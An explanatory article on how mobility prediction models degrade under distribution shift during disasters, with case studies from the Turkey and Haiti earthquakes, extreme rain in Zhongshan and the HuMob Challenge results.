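# How prediction models fail when normal conditions give way to disaster, and how transfer methods perform

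## Prediction models, human mobility and distribution shift

A prediction model is a function that uses available information, such as the hour, the weather and the past week's traffic, to estimate something unknown, such as traffic an hour from now. Researchers fit the function to past records, and it works as long as the future resembles those records. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire can end that resemblance within hours. Weather and electricity demand forecasts have the same problem, but it is clearest in human mobility, the movement of people over time.

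Ordinary movement is highly repetitive, which makes it easy to learn from. Gunkel, Mühlhäuser and Tundis (2025), in *Machine learning for human mobility during disasters*, point out that a disaster can disturb it by putting roads and railways out of use and by leading people to abandon their routines. Because some regularities survive, such as the influence of home, workplace and social ties on where people go, researchers try transfer learning, which uses knowledge from a data-rich setting (the source) to improve predictions in a data-poor one (the target).

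### Training on past data

Let x stand for the inputs available at the moment of prediction and y for the outcome. Training starts from n past cases in which both are on record and adjusts the function f until its average error over those cases is as small as possible. With squared error, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

*ReMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to forecast how movement recovers after a disaster. Each case is one US census tract in one disaster, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual recovery on each day, averaged over all days and cases. Models that choose from a list of places usually minimise cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the place the person actually visited.

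Developers test a model trained this way on past cases held out of training. The average error on those cases estimates the average error on future ones, provided that both come from the same probability distribution. If P is the distribution behind the training data and Q is the distribution of the cases the model is used on, a good test score is evidence of a low expected error under P. It puts no limit on the error under Q unless Q is related to P. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example, a yes-or-no task in which Q reverses the probabilities of the two answers, so the better a model fits P, the worse it does under Q. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the problem is unlearnable unless something stays the same between training and use.

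Including a disaster in the training data may not help much either, because a few unusual days barely change the average error. Three storm days in three years make up 0.27 per cent of the days. If a model's squared error on those days is ten times its usual level, its average squared error rises by only about 2.5 per cent.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. To see what has changed, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

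P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x)

Here P(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is once the inputs are fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and output, P(y|x), stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced it in 2000. For example, a model might predict the flow past a motorway junction from the flow a few kilometres upstream. During an evacuation, the upstream flow may be far heavier than on any normal day, but the flow at the junction may still depend on it in the same way.

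In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs lead to a different outcome. A commuter who is at home at eight on a Monday morning normally goes to the office next. Under an evacuation order, the same person at the same place and time goes to a shelter or stays home.

The two shifts do different damage, as a standard identity for squared error makes clear. At any given input x, the expected squared error of a model is

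Var(y|x) + (E[y|x] − f(x))²

where Var(y|x) is the scatter of outcomes that no model can remove and E[y|x] is the average outcome for that input. Under covariate shift both terms keep their values at every x, and Q only alters how much each x counts. The model gets into trouble if Q concentrates on inputs for which there were few training cases to pin f down, and more data from that region would cure it. Under concept shift E[y|x] itself moves. Suppose 5,000 people enter a business district between eight and nine on a normal Monday, and 500 do so after an earthquake. A model that has learned normal Mondays perfectly is wrong by 4,500, and no number of further normal Mondays will reduce the error.

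The type of shift a disaster produces depends partly on which variables the modeller includes in x. If "evacuation order in force" is one of the inputs, the commuter's trip to the shelter is a response to a new input, and the problem becomes, in principle, covariate shift. This helps only if the training data include past evacuations, because otherwise the model cannot learn the effect of an order.

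*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for cases where P(x) stays fixed while P(y|x) changes. The broader sense, any change in P(y|x), suits disasters better because they usually alter the inputs too. In label shift, or prior probability shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(y), change while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Covariate and label shift can occur together, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses this combination as one shift followed by the other. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* notes that data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift when outcomes in the target are still unknown. A method that corrects for one of them therefore relies on an assumption about what the disaster has left unchanged.

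### Four prediction tasks

Next-location models use the places an individual has visited to rank candidate places by how likely the person is to visit each one next. Luca, Barlacchi and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Human Mobility* that some models predict map coordinates instead. Feeding each prediction back into the model as if it were a real visit generates a whole trajectory, which can run for days.

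Flow prediction forecasts how many people move rather than where each person goes. Researchers usually divide a city into cells and predict each cell's inflow and outflow from earlier counts. Inflow is the number of people in the cell now who were not there one time step earlier, and outflow is the number there now who will be elsewhere one step later. A more demanding version predicts the origin–destination matrix, which contains the flow between every pair of cells.

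Road-traffic prediction is flow prediction on a fixed network. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation*, Rahman and Hasan (2022) define the task as learning a function that uses traffic from several past time steps to predict flow on every road segment over several future steps. They forecast one to six hours ahead, which gives an agency time to open a hard shoulder to traffic or change the signals. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) addresses the same task with data from 12 hurricanes.

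Recovery prediction begins after the disaster has struck. Lyu and Zhang's team add up all movements into and out of a census tract each day and divide the total by the tract's level before the event. A value of 1 means normal mobility, and 0.6 means 40 per cent of the usual movement is missing. They smooth the series over three days. The model then uses the values from nine days before the event to five days after it to forecast the following seven days. Dividing by the earlier level puts a busy city centre and a quiet suburb on the same scale, but it discards the number of people involved.

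### Where the records come from

Phones supply most of the data on individuals. Network operators log which mast handled each call or text message, so these records locate a person only roughly and only when the phone is in use. Satellite positioning (GPS) is accurate to within metres but fails inside buildings and tunnels. Check-ins on social media name the exact venue, but only when the user chooses to post.

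Researchers generally coarsen such records before sharing them. *Metropolitan Scale and Longitudinal Dataset of Anonymized Human Mobility Trajectories* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2023) provides smartphone records from an unnamed Japanese metropolitan area, drawn from a sample of about 5 per cent of the population. The dataset gives each position as a cell 500 metres square and each time as a half-hour slot. One file covers 100,000 people over 75 days of ordinary life, and another covers 25,000 people before and during an unspecified 15-day emergency. The disaster data in *Predicting Human Mobility during Extreme Events via LLM-Enhanced Cross-City Learning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) consist of positioning requests from users of a mobile app in seven Chinese cities. They cover six or seven normal days and between six and 14 days of extreme rainfall for each city.

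Companies sell app visit records built from the same kind of signal. Lyu and colleagues take their recovery data from Veraset, which pools anonymised locations from many phone apps. The data comprise more than 219 million visits across 18 US disasters between 2019 and 2025. Like all phone data, they cover only part of the population, and people who use the contributing apps may not move like everyone else.

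Florida's transport department has microwave radar detectors along almost all of the state's interstate highways. They count passing vehicles in real time, whether or not anyone inside carries a phone, but do not record where a vehicle came from or where it is going. *Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane* (2023) combines detector counts with Facebook data on population movement. All these sources have far fewer records of disasters than of normal days.

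### Model families

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a running summary, called the hidden state, at each step. In the simplest version, the influence of early steps fades over a long sequence. Two refinements, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add. Luca and colleagues found such networks throughout the literature on next-location prediction. To predict flows on a grid of cells, many researchers combine them with convolutional networks, which process the city as an image to find patterns among neighbouring cells.

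Graph networks do a similar job for road networks. In Rahman and Hasan's model, each detector is a node, and the weight of the link between two nodes depends on the current travel time between them. The model recalculates these weights at every time step. A graph layer replaces the readings at each node with a weighted mixture of its own readings and its neighbours', so congestion at one junction can inform the forecast for the next. The mixed readings then go into an LSTM, which models how they change over time.

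Transformers rely on a mechanism called attention. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains it by comparison with vector autoregression, a classical method that forecasts several series at once as a weighted sum of their past values, with fixed weights. A transformer also uses a weighted sum, but computes new weights for each stretch of input, so a day last week can count for more than yesterday if it looks more relevant. The rule that produces these weights is learned from training data and does not change as the model forecasts. Large language models are transformers trained to predict text. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) surveys their use on movement data, where they can take in descriptions of places, purposes and events that a table of coordinates leaves out.

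Pretrained time-series models are developed in much the same way as language models, but for numerical data. A developer trains one large model on many series from many fields, and users then apply it to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer with 120 million parameters that takes up to 8,192 past time steps as input. It alternates between attention over time within one series and attention across related series, such as traffic counts and a weather forecast. It returns a range of quantiles as well as a central estimate, so users can see how uncertain the forecast is. Much of its training data is synthetic, which widens the variety of patterns it learns from.

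That variety should help when conditions change, but *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) lists robustness to distribution shift among the open questions about such models. Chen and Wang similarly criticize modern forecasting models in general for mostly rescaling their inputs and relying on recent history, whereas econometricians have specific tools for sudden breaks in a series.

### Scores

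| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the errors, ignoring their sign | Lower |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared error | Lower |
| R² | Share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for | Higher |
| Acc@1 | Share of cases in which the top-ranked place is the true one | Higher |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | Average of 1 divided by the rank given to the true place | Higher |
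| Dynamic time warping (DTW) | Total distance between two trajectories after the best alignment in time | Lower |
| GEO-BLEU | Similarity of short runs of places in two trajectories | Higher |

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. Four errors of 10 vehicles give 10 on both scores, whereas three perfect predictions and one error of 40 give an MAE of 10 and an RMSE of 20. The difference matters in disasters because a few badly predicted hours can account for most of the total error. Both scores are in the units of the outcome, so an RMSE in vehicles per hour can't be compared with an RMSE in fractions of normal mobility.

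R² is unitless and equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A disaster can greatly increase the spread of outcomes, so R² can stay the same while the errors grow.

When a model outputs a ranked list of places, Acc@1 is the share of predictions that rank the true place first, and Acc@10 is the share that rank it in the top ten. MRR is the average of the reciprocal of the true place's rank, so lower positions count for partial credit. If the true place comes first, second and fourth in three cases, Acc@1 is 0.33 and MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

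Comparing whole trajectories requires other measures. Dynamic time warping matches the steps of the predicted and real trajectories in order, so that the total distance between matched steps is as small as possible. One step can match several consecutive steps in the other trajectory. *GEO-BLEU* (Shimizu, Tsubouchi and Yabe, 2021) adapts a machine translation score to compare runs of one, two and three consecutive places, wherever in the trajectory they occur. The GEO-BLEU score is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the places get farther apart.

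Dynamic time warping and GEO-BLEU can disagree sharply. Shimizu and colleagues give the example of two trips around the same circle, 10 kilometres in radius, that start at opposite points. Dynamic time warping rates the trips as far apart because the travellers are on opposite sides of the circle at any moment. GEO-BLEU rates them as nearly identical because they pass through almost all the same places in the same local order. Dynamic time warping is more useful to a rescue planner who needs to know where people are at six in the evening, while GEO-BLEU is better for judging whether a model has captured people's habits.

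## What a disaster changes in mobility data

Suppose phone records normally show 1,000 trips an hour into a business district, but only 500 on the morning after an earthquake. Half the usual travellers may have decided to stay away, or a collapsed bridge may have stopped them. Or all 1,000 people may have travelled as usual while half the phone masts had no power. Gunkel and colleagues separate changes in behaviour from damage to the transport network. Changes in measurement matter just as much for prediction, because a model learns only from the records.

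### People, city and instruments

Disasters lead people to flee, shelter at home or move in with relatives. *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data* (Wilson et al., 2016) estimates from the records of 12 million phones that 390,000 more people than normal left the Kathmandu valley after the 2015 Nepal earthquake. A model whose only inputs are the hour, the weekday and recent movements has no input that explains such an exodus. The same inputs are now followed by different movements, a change called concept shift.

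Damage to the city is harder to classify. Let s stand for the state of the city, meaning which roads, stations and shops are open. A model without s among its inputs learns an average over the states that occurred in training:

P(y|x) = Σₛ P(y|x, s) P(s|x)

Suppose a bridge was shut on 1 per cent of past days, and that 1,000 people an hour crossed it when it was open. A model without the bridge's status among its inputs learns to predict 990, and will still predict 990 after the bridge collapses. P(s|x) has changed, so P(y|x) has changed too, and the model faces concept shift even if people respond to a closed bridge as they always have. As with an evacuation order, adding the bridge's status to the inputs turns this into covariate shift, provided the training data include similar closures. If all five of a city's bridges collapse at once, past closures of a single bridge are of little use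 for predicting where the traffic will go.

Heavy evacuation traffic on undamaged roads is covariate shift from the start, provided people drive as they normally do.

Measurement can be described with one more equation. If y is the true number of trips and r is the share that the equipment records, relative to normal, the recorded number is

z = r × y

A reading of 500 could mean r = 1 and y = 500 or r = 0.5 and y = 1,000, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. When a model is trained on z, a fall in r resembles concept shift because the same inputs come with lower recorded outcomes, even if nobody has behaved differently. Faulty inputs also cause forecast errors. If an upstream detector registers 200 vehicles when 400 are passing, the downstream forecast will be too low even though the relation between the true flows has not changed.

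| Change | Example | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| People respond differently to the same circumstances | Commuters stay with relatives on a working Monday | Concept shift |
| The city changes and the inputs omit the change | A bridge collapses and the model has no data on closures | Concept shift |
| The city changes and the inputs include the change | The model knows of the closure and similar ones occurred in training | Covariate shift |
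| Inputs take unusual values but the relation holds | Evacuees fill a motorway that remains fully open | Covariate shift |
| Equipment records a smaller share of trips | Phone masts lose power | Resembles concept shift, but behaviour may be unchanged |

Definitions can also make behaviour appear to change. A common method counts people as displaced when their phones appear somewhere other than their assigned home location. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) points out that this does not distinguish displacement from routine commuting. If the mast near a commuter's home fails, the records may place that person only at work, and the method could count them as displaced even though they sleep at home every night.

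### The 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

All three kinds of change occurred together in February 2023, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria. TelecomTalk's *Turkcell Records Highest Postpaid Subscriber Addition in 13 Years* quotes a statement from the mobile operator Turkcell that almost half of its 3,300 base stations in the region were out of service on the first day, mainly because of power cuts and destruction. According to CONVERGE's *Mapping the communication and coordination networks in response to the Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes* (2023), operators had mounted base stations on buildings, and mobile replacements began to arrive only after two or three days.

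By 11 February, five days after the earthquakes, 3G data connectivity in Turkey was back to 90 per cent of normal, but the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (2023), a humanitarian network, still found pockets without service across the affected areas. An earlier bulletin from the cluster had described connections in Hatay province as unstable. The share of trips recorded therefore varied by day and by district while people were leaving.

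*A novel activity space approach to discover displacement patterns* (Aydoğdu, Danış and colleagues, 2025) used call records from about 127,700 Turkcell users who had spent at least 90 per cent of their time in the earthquake region beforehand, some 70,000 of them Turkish citizens and 58,000 Syrian refugees. The researchers identified places where a phone had stayed for at least two hours, grouped nearby ones into areas, and rated each area's familiarity by how many nights the person had spent there before the earthquakes. They counted a lasting move from familiar to unfamiliar areas as displacement.

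With a minimum stay of 14 days, this method identified about 10,500 displaced people. A method based on home locations, applied to the same records at the level of individual masts, identified 3,700. Cutting the minimum stay to three days almost doubled the new method's count. Aydoğdu and colleagues compare choosing the settings to changing the zoom on a microscope, and they do not think one setting can suit every purpose. Two forecasting models can therefore predict different numbers of displaced people simply because their training labels were based on different definitions of displacement.

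Among people the method identified as displaced, 56 per cent of Turkish citizens moved on the first day, against 36 per cent of Syrians. The researchers attribute the delay to refugees' poorer access to transport, weaker legal protection and more limited social networks. A model with no input related to these differences will learn one average response that is too slow for the Turkish citizens and too fast for the Syrians. However, almost half of the network's regional stations were down when the first-day figures were recorded, so part of the gap could reflect where coverage failed.

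To limit the effect of outages, Aydoğdu and colleagues used only masts that worked throughout the study period. This avoids mistaking a mast failure for people leaving, but, as they acknowledge, it may leave out displaced people from the most heavily damaged areas. Their method also assumes that people remain at their last known location until the records show a new one, so anyone whose phone stops producing records appears to have stayed there.

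Across the affected cities, phone-based estimates of how many Turkish citizens left had a correlation of 0.94 with official address registrations, so the phone data captured which cities lost the most people. The estimated numbers were less accurate, too low in Hatay and Adıyaman and too high in Gaziantep and Kahramanmaraş. Some of the disagreement may come from people who left briefly and returned, because the official figures count address changes over the whole of 2023, while the phone estimates cover less than a month after the earthquakes.

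*Prediction of internal migration after an earthquake with call detail records* (Hu, Aydoğdu and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's home location as the mast they used most often between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. By this definition, 15,817 people moved to another city between January and March 2023 and 140,750 stayed in the same one. About 10 per cent moved, but that includes ordinary moves and any that took place before the earthquakes. Many people did not go far, as 40.74 per cent of the flows between districts were within the same city.

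Hu and colleagues also tried to predict the flows. A gravity model, in which the flow between two districts increases with their populations and decreases with the distance between them, reached an R² of only 0.148. A machine-learning model that also used wealth and building damage reached 0.601 when the researchers divided each combined feature by distance, and 0.063 when they did not. The higher score suggests that information about the disaster can help predict part of the change in behaviour. But the team trained and tested the model on different flows from the same disaster, so its training data included people's responses to these earthquakes, which data from normal months would not.

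### Predictability after the 2010 Haiti earthquake

Disrupted movement can still follow regular patterns. In *Predictability of population displacement after the 2010 Haiti earthquake*, Lu, Bengtsson and Holme (2012) analysed the movements of 1.9 million phone users from 42 days before the earthquake to 341 days after it. They estimated that the population of the capital, Port-au-Prince, had fallen by 23 per cent within 19 days. People travelled farther than before, but their movements remained highly predictable and became slightly more so in the first three months. Those who left the capital tended to go where they already had strong social ties.

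"Predictable" has a technical meaning here. Researchers first calculate the entropy S of a person's sequence of locations, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is once the earlier ones are known. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives a ceiling Π on the share of steps that any method could predict correctly. For a person who visits N places, the ceiling is the solution to

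S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For example, with two places and an entropy of 0.47 bits, Π is 0.9, so even the best possible method would be wrong about one time in ten.

This ceiling applies to the best possible method for a given sequence, and a model trained on earlier data may fall far below it. For example, someone might alternate between home and office before an earthquake, and between a shelter and a food distribution point afterwards. Both sequences have zero entropy and a ceiling of 100 per cent, because each place determines the next. A model that has learned only the first sequence gets every step of the second wrong, because it has to predict the specific place, while entropy depends only on the pattern of visits.

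Researchers also calculate the ceiling from weeks of movement data recorded after the disaster, but a model used on the second day has only one day of the new pattern to learn from.

A model may give too little weight to the right destination even when it appears in the old records. For example, if a worker in the capital spends two days a year in a parent's village, a model trained on ordinary days will put the chance of finding the worker there at about half a per cent. After an earthquake, the village may be the most likely destination. The worker's history contains the social ties that Lu and colleagues found so informative, but using them after a disaster requires a different rule from the one that predicts movement on an ordinary day. Because those ties are already in the data, researchers hope to transfer some knowledge from normal times even under concept shift.

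Li, Dejby and colleagues (2019) disagree that movement in Haiti stayed regular. In *Estimating the resilience to natural disasters by using call detail records*, they used the same dataset and selected 37,839 people they had identified as displaced. These people changed location more often after the earthquake, which the researchers interpret as a loss of regularity. To calculate step entropy, one of their main measures, they merge consecutive days in the same place and take the logarithm of the number of ways to order the remaining visits.

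Step entropy can rise while predictability stays high. If A and B are two places, a week recorded as AAABAAA shortens to ABA, which has three possible orderings and a step entropy of 1.1 in natural logarithms. The week ABABABA has 35 orderings and a step entropy of 3.6, although the alternation is trivial to predict. The two teams also studied different people, because Li and colleagues deliberately selected those with a break in their routine. The two teams' findings are compatible if displaced people moved more often but in patterns that a method using the order of visits could still learn.

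Distance can also understate disruption. Li and colleagues found that many displaced people made fewer long trips and more short ones. A measure dominated by long trips can therefore suggest that these people are back to normal when they are not.

### Returners and explorers

Total movement can stay nearly the same while individuals change their habits. *Mobility Behavior Evolution During Extended Emergencies* (Armantalab, Hawkins and Kontar, 2025) examines this in the Japanese phone dataset that Yabe and colleagues released. It compares 15 normal days with the 15 emergency days for 25,000 people, choosing periods that both began on a Monday and had a public holiday the following Monday.

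The researchers divided people into returners, who move mostly among a few favourite places, and explorers, who range more widely. They used the radius of gyration, the typical distance of a person's visits from their average position. They calculated it once for all visits and once for only the k most visited places, then divided the second figure by the first. A ratio near 1 means that the favourite places account for most of the person's range. People with a ratio above one half are classed as returners, and those below it as explorers.

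With k set to 4, 49.13 per cent of explorers became returners during the emergency, and 36.27 per cent of returners became explorers. If the two groups had been equal in size, about 43 per cent of people would have switched, but the share of returners would have risen by only six percentage points because most switches would have offset each other. The median radius in the fitted distribution was also only about 5 per cent lower during the emergency. A model of total flows might cope with changes of this size, while a next-location model might mispredict where many individuals went next.

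The emergency may not have caused all this switching. Armantalab and colleagues give no rate of switching between two normal fortnights, and people close to the boundary between returners and explorers could cross it after a few unusual trips. There is better evidence that the population as a whole changed. Returners outnumbered explorers from k = 4 upwards in the normal period, and from k = 3 in the emergency. The threshold was also 4 in three other normal fortnights, so the choice of dates is unlikely to explain the drop to 3.

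This difference appeared only with two weeks of data. Over seven days, the two periods gave the same value, perhaps because a week captures mainly essential places, such as home and work, which people visit in both periods. Values from windows of different lengths are not comparable, because the value for normal days rises to 5 over four weeks and 6 over six weeks.

Explorers in the Japanese data made fewer long trips during the emergency. *Returners and explorers dichotomy in the face of natural hazards* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had found the opposite in Florida during Hurricane Ian. Armantalab and colleagues suggest that geography may explain the difference, because the Japanese data come from a dense city and the Florida data mostly from sparsely populated areas. The Florida study also covered only four days. A model trained on one of these events would have predicted the wrong change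 in how far explorers travelled in the other. Because the Japanese dataset identifies neither the city nor the emergency, outsiders cannot check how much of the change came from closures or lost signals.

### A two-week disruption, hour by hour

A small forecasting model makes the consequences easy to follow. It predicts the flow in the next hour as half of last hour's flow plus half of the flow in the same hour last week:

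forecast = 0.5 × last hour + 0.5 × same hour last week

For simplicity, suppose the normal flow is 1,000 trips every hour. A disaster cuts it to 200 for two weeks, then it immediately returns to 1,000.

| Period | Actual flow | Forecast for the first hour | Forecast for later hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last normal week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First disrupted week | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Second disrupted week | 200 | 200 | 200 |
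| First week after recovery | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Second week after recovery | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first forecast is 800 trips too high because both inputs predate the disaster. An hour later, the model averages the current reading of 200 with last week's 1,000 and predicts 600, which is 400 too high. This error lasts for the remaining 167 hours of the week, and new readings don't reduce it because they are also 200. The lasting error equals the weight on last week multiplied by the size of the drop. Relying entirely on the last hour would remove it, but would make a real model worse on normal days, when traffic at seven in the morning is a poor guide to traffic at eight.

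In the second week the forecasts are correct because the model now bases them on data from the disaster. In the third week the city is back to normal, but the model predicts 200 at first and then 600 for the rest of the week. The model is therefore wrong in the first week of the two-week disruption and again in the week after it ends. The overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly, so the average signed error over the three weeks is zero even though the forecasts were wrong in two of them.

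An operator could replace the disrupted weeks in the history with the last normal week. At recovery, the first forecast would then be 600 and the next 1,000, so the error would last only an hour. If the operator did this too early, however, the forecasts in the second disrupted week would be 600 instead of the correct 200. The operator therefore has to recognise when recovery begins, because the disaster readings are useful until then and harmful afterwards.

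Failed equipment distorts the historical data in the same way. Suppose the true flow stays at 1,000 throughout, but a power cut reduces the recorded flow to 200 for two weeks. Once the power returns, the model predicts 200 and then 600.

Recovery is usually gradual. *Universality of population recovery patterns after disasters* (2019) fitted a falling exponential curve to the share of people still away from home after five disasters. While the flow is rising, last week's lower value biases the forecast downward. The old pattern is also not always the right one to restore. Li and colleagues estimated that 77 per cent of the displaced people they followed in Haiti had resettled 17 weeks after the earthquake, but only 49 per cent had done so at their exact former home. For the others, records from before the disaster describe daily routines that start from a home where they no longer live.

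## How much accuracy models lose

The most direct way to measure the damage is to train a model on normal data and compare its scores on normal days and on disaster days. The drop combines two effects. The model has learned regularities that no longer hold, and the disaster may also be harder to predict for any model, even one with plenty of disaster data to learn from. Let E(A, B) be the error of a model trained under conditions A and tested under conditions B, with N for normal and D for disaster. Then

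E(N, D) − E(N, N) = [E(N, D) − E(D, D)] + [E(D, D) − E(N, N)]

The difference E(N, D) − E(D, D) is the mismatch error, the extra error caused by training under the wrong conditions. Transfer methods are meant to reduce it. The difference E(D, D) − E(N, N) is the added difficulty of the disaster, which would remain even with suitable training data. This second difference can be negative. For example, if a storm keeps everyone at home, a model trained on such storms may be right more often during the storm than a model trained on normal days is on a normal day.

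### Extreme rain in Zhongshan

Tang and colleagues measured the total drop in accuracy in Zhongshan, one of their seven Chinese cities, using data from seven normal days and 13 days of extreme rainfall. They trained several next-location models on the normal days only. DeepMove combines a recurrent network with attention, Flashback is a recurrent network that emphasises periodic patterns in past visits, and STiSAN+ uses attention to weigh the timing of visits and the distances between them.

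| Model | Acc@1, normal | Acc@1, extreme rain | Change | MRR, normal | MRR, extreme rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMove | 0.255 | 0.135 | −46.9% | 0.286 | 0.183 | −36.0% |
| Flashback | 0.158 | 0.085 | −45.8% | 0.134 | 0.117 | −13.0% |
| STiSAN+ | 0.289 | 0.187 | −35.2% | 0.320 | 0.219 | −31.6% |

On average, DeepMove and Flashback lost 46.4 per cent of their accuracy and 24.5 per cent of their mean reciprocal rank. DeepMove's top prediction was correct about one time in four on normal days and one time in seven during the rain. The true place was among its top ten predictions 49 per cent of the time on normal days and 28 per cent during the rain.

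The reported average loss in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is probably too low. The paper gives Flashback a normal MRR of 0.134 and a normal Acc@1 of 0.158, but a model's MRR cannot be lower than its Acc@1, because every correct first choice adds 1 to the sum that is averaged to give MRR. If the other figures are right, Flashback's normal MRR was at least 0.158, so its loss was at least 26 per cent and the average loss at least 31 per cent. The results for two simpler networks are also uncertain, because the paper contains two different extreme-rain scores for each. The accuracy of one of them, a plain GRU, either fell by 46 per cent or rose by 20 per cent, depending on which score is correct. The DeepMove and STiSAN+ scores have neither problem.

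Tang and colleagues attribute the losses to people being in different parts of the city and staying put more often. The kinds of trips changed too. The researchers grouped trips into types using features such as the roads and businesses at either end. A network trained on normal days predicted the type of the next trip correctly 69 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 44 per cent in extreme rain.

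Much of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between the training data and disaster conditions. DeepMob, a model for emergencies that was trained on part of the rainy period, reached an Acc@1 of 0.218 on the rest of it, compared with 0.135 for DeepMove. The two models differ in design, so DeepMob's score only roughly indicates what DeepMove could have achieved with the same data. But Tang and colleagues' method, which draws on data from extreme rainfall in other cities, also brought DeepMove back to about its normal accuracy. Both results come from one city and one spell of rain.

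### The HuMob Challenge

The HuMob Challenge 2023 was a public competition based on YJMob100K, the Japanese phone dataset that Yabe and colleagues released. In the normal task, entrants received all 75 days of movement for 80,000 people and the first 60 days for another 20,000, whose locations they had to predict for the last 15 days. The emergency task had the same form, but its last 15 days were the emergency period, and it was smaller, with complete records for 22,500 people and another 2,500 to predict.

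The winner, LP-BERT, is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden days in a person's record, as a language model can learn by filling in missing words. *Personalized human mobility prediction for HuMob challenge* (Suzuki, Furuta and Fukazawa, 2023) describes another entry, which used a separate model for each person. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compare the three best entries with their own later model, STaBERT, in *Classical Feature Embeddings Help in BERT-Based Human Mobility Prediction*.

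| Model | GEO-BLEU, normal | GEO-BLEU, emergency | Change | DTW, normal | DTW, emergency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-BERT | 0.344 | 0.224 | −35% | 30.0 | 44.8 | +49% |
| GeoFormer | 0.316 | 0.183 | −42% | 26.2 | 37.8 | +44% |
| MOBB | 0.327 | 0.223 | −32% | 38.7 | 54.3 | +40% |
| Separate models | 0.234 | 0.147 | −37% | 31.7 | 45.0 | +42% |
| STaBERT | 0.750 | 0.264 | −65% | 20.9 | 52.4 | +150% |

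The four competition entries' GEO-BLEU scores fell by 32 to 42 per cent and their DTW distances grew by 40 to 49 per cent, but the tasks also differed in ways other than the emergency.

The emergency task had complete records for little more than a quarter as many people as the normal task, and less training data can lower the score even without an emergency. Liu and colleagues trained their base model, built on LP-BERT, on half of the normal data and obtained a GEO-BLEU of 0.247, which is 28 per cent below LP-BERT's competition score. The comparison is rough because the 0.247 comes from their own validation, but it suggests that the smaller dataset could explain much of LP-BERT's loss of accuracy.

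The separate models are less exposed to this problem. Suzuki and colleagues trained each one on a single person's history and used other people's data only to identify groups with similar habits. Accuracy still fell by 37 per cent, which suggests that the emergency itself reduced it. However, the team also used fewer input features in the emergency task, which may explain part of the loss.

Their preliminary trials, on samples of 20 people, did not show the loss. The best scores were 0.23 for the normal task and 0.24 for the emergency task. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.05, and a trial this small can easily miss a drop from 0.23 to 0.15.

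The other confound makes the emergency look less damaging than it was. Entrants had the emergency movements of 22,500 other people, from which a model could learn, for example, that a business district had emptied. Nobody has such records when a real disaster begins. The emergency scores are therefore closer to E(D, D) than to E(N, D), and the drop leaves out much of the accuracy lost to mismatch. The smaller dataset has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

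### Features that helped only in normal times

STaBERT extends LP-BERT with information about places and time. For each cell, it uses the number of places in each of 85 categories, such as restaurants and parks. It also uses the day of the week, whether it is a weekend, and the part of the day. In the normal task, these features help with the less regular trips people make after work, which LP-BERT tends to miss.

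STaBERT's additions to LP-BERT more than doubled the GEO-BLEU score in normal conditions, from 0.344 to 0.750, but raised it only from 0.224 to 0.264 in the emergency. STaBERT's emergency predictions matched more short runs of places than LP-BERT's did, but its whole trajectories were farther from the real ones, with a DTW distance of 52.4 against 44.8. GeoFormer had the best DTW distance in the emergency and the lowest GEO-BLEU of the four models that Liu and colleagues compared. STaBERT had led on both scores in the normal task, so the normal results would have been a poor guide to which model best predicts whole trajectories in an emergency.

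Liu and colleagues suggest that the place data were out of date, because the dataset still listed places that might have closed. This would be concept shift, because people were likely to visit a supermarket on their way home from work in normal conditions, but would not visit the same supermarket once it had closed. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by updating the place data or by removing the place features in the emergency task. The time features could have failed too, since a Friday evening in an emergency may have little in common with a normal one. The smaller dataset may also have contributed, since STaBERT scored only 0.496 with half the normal data.

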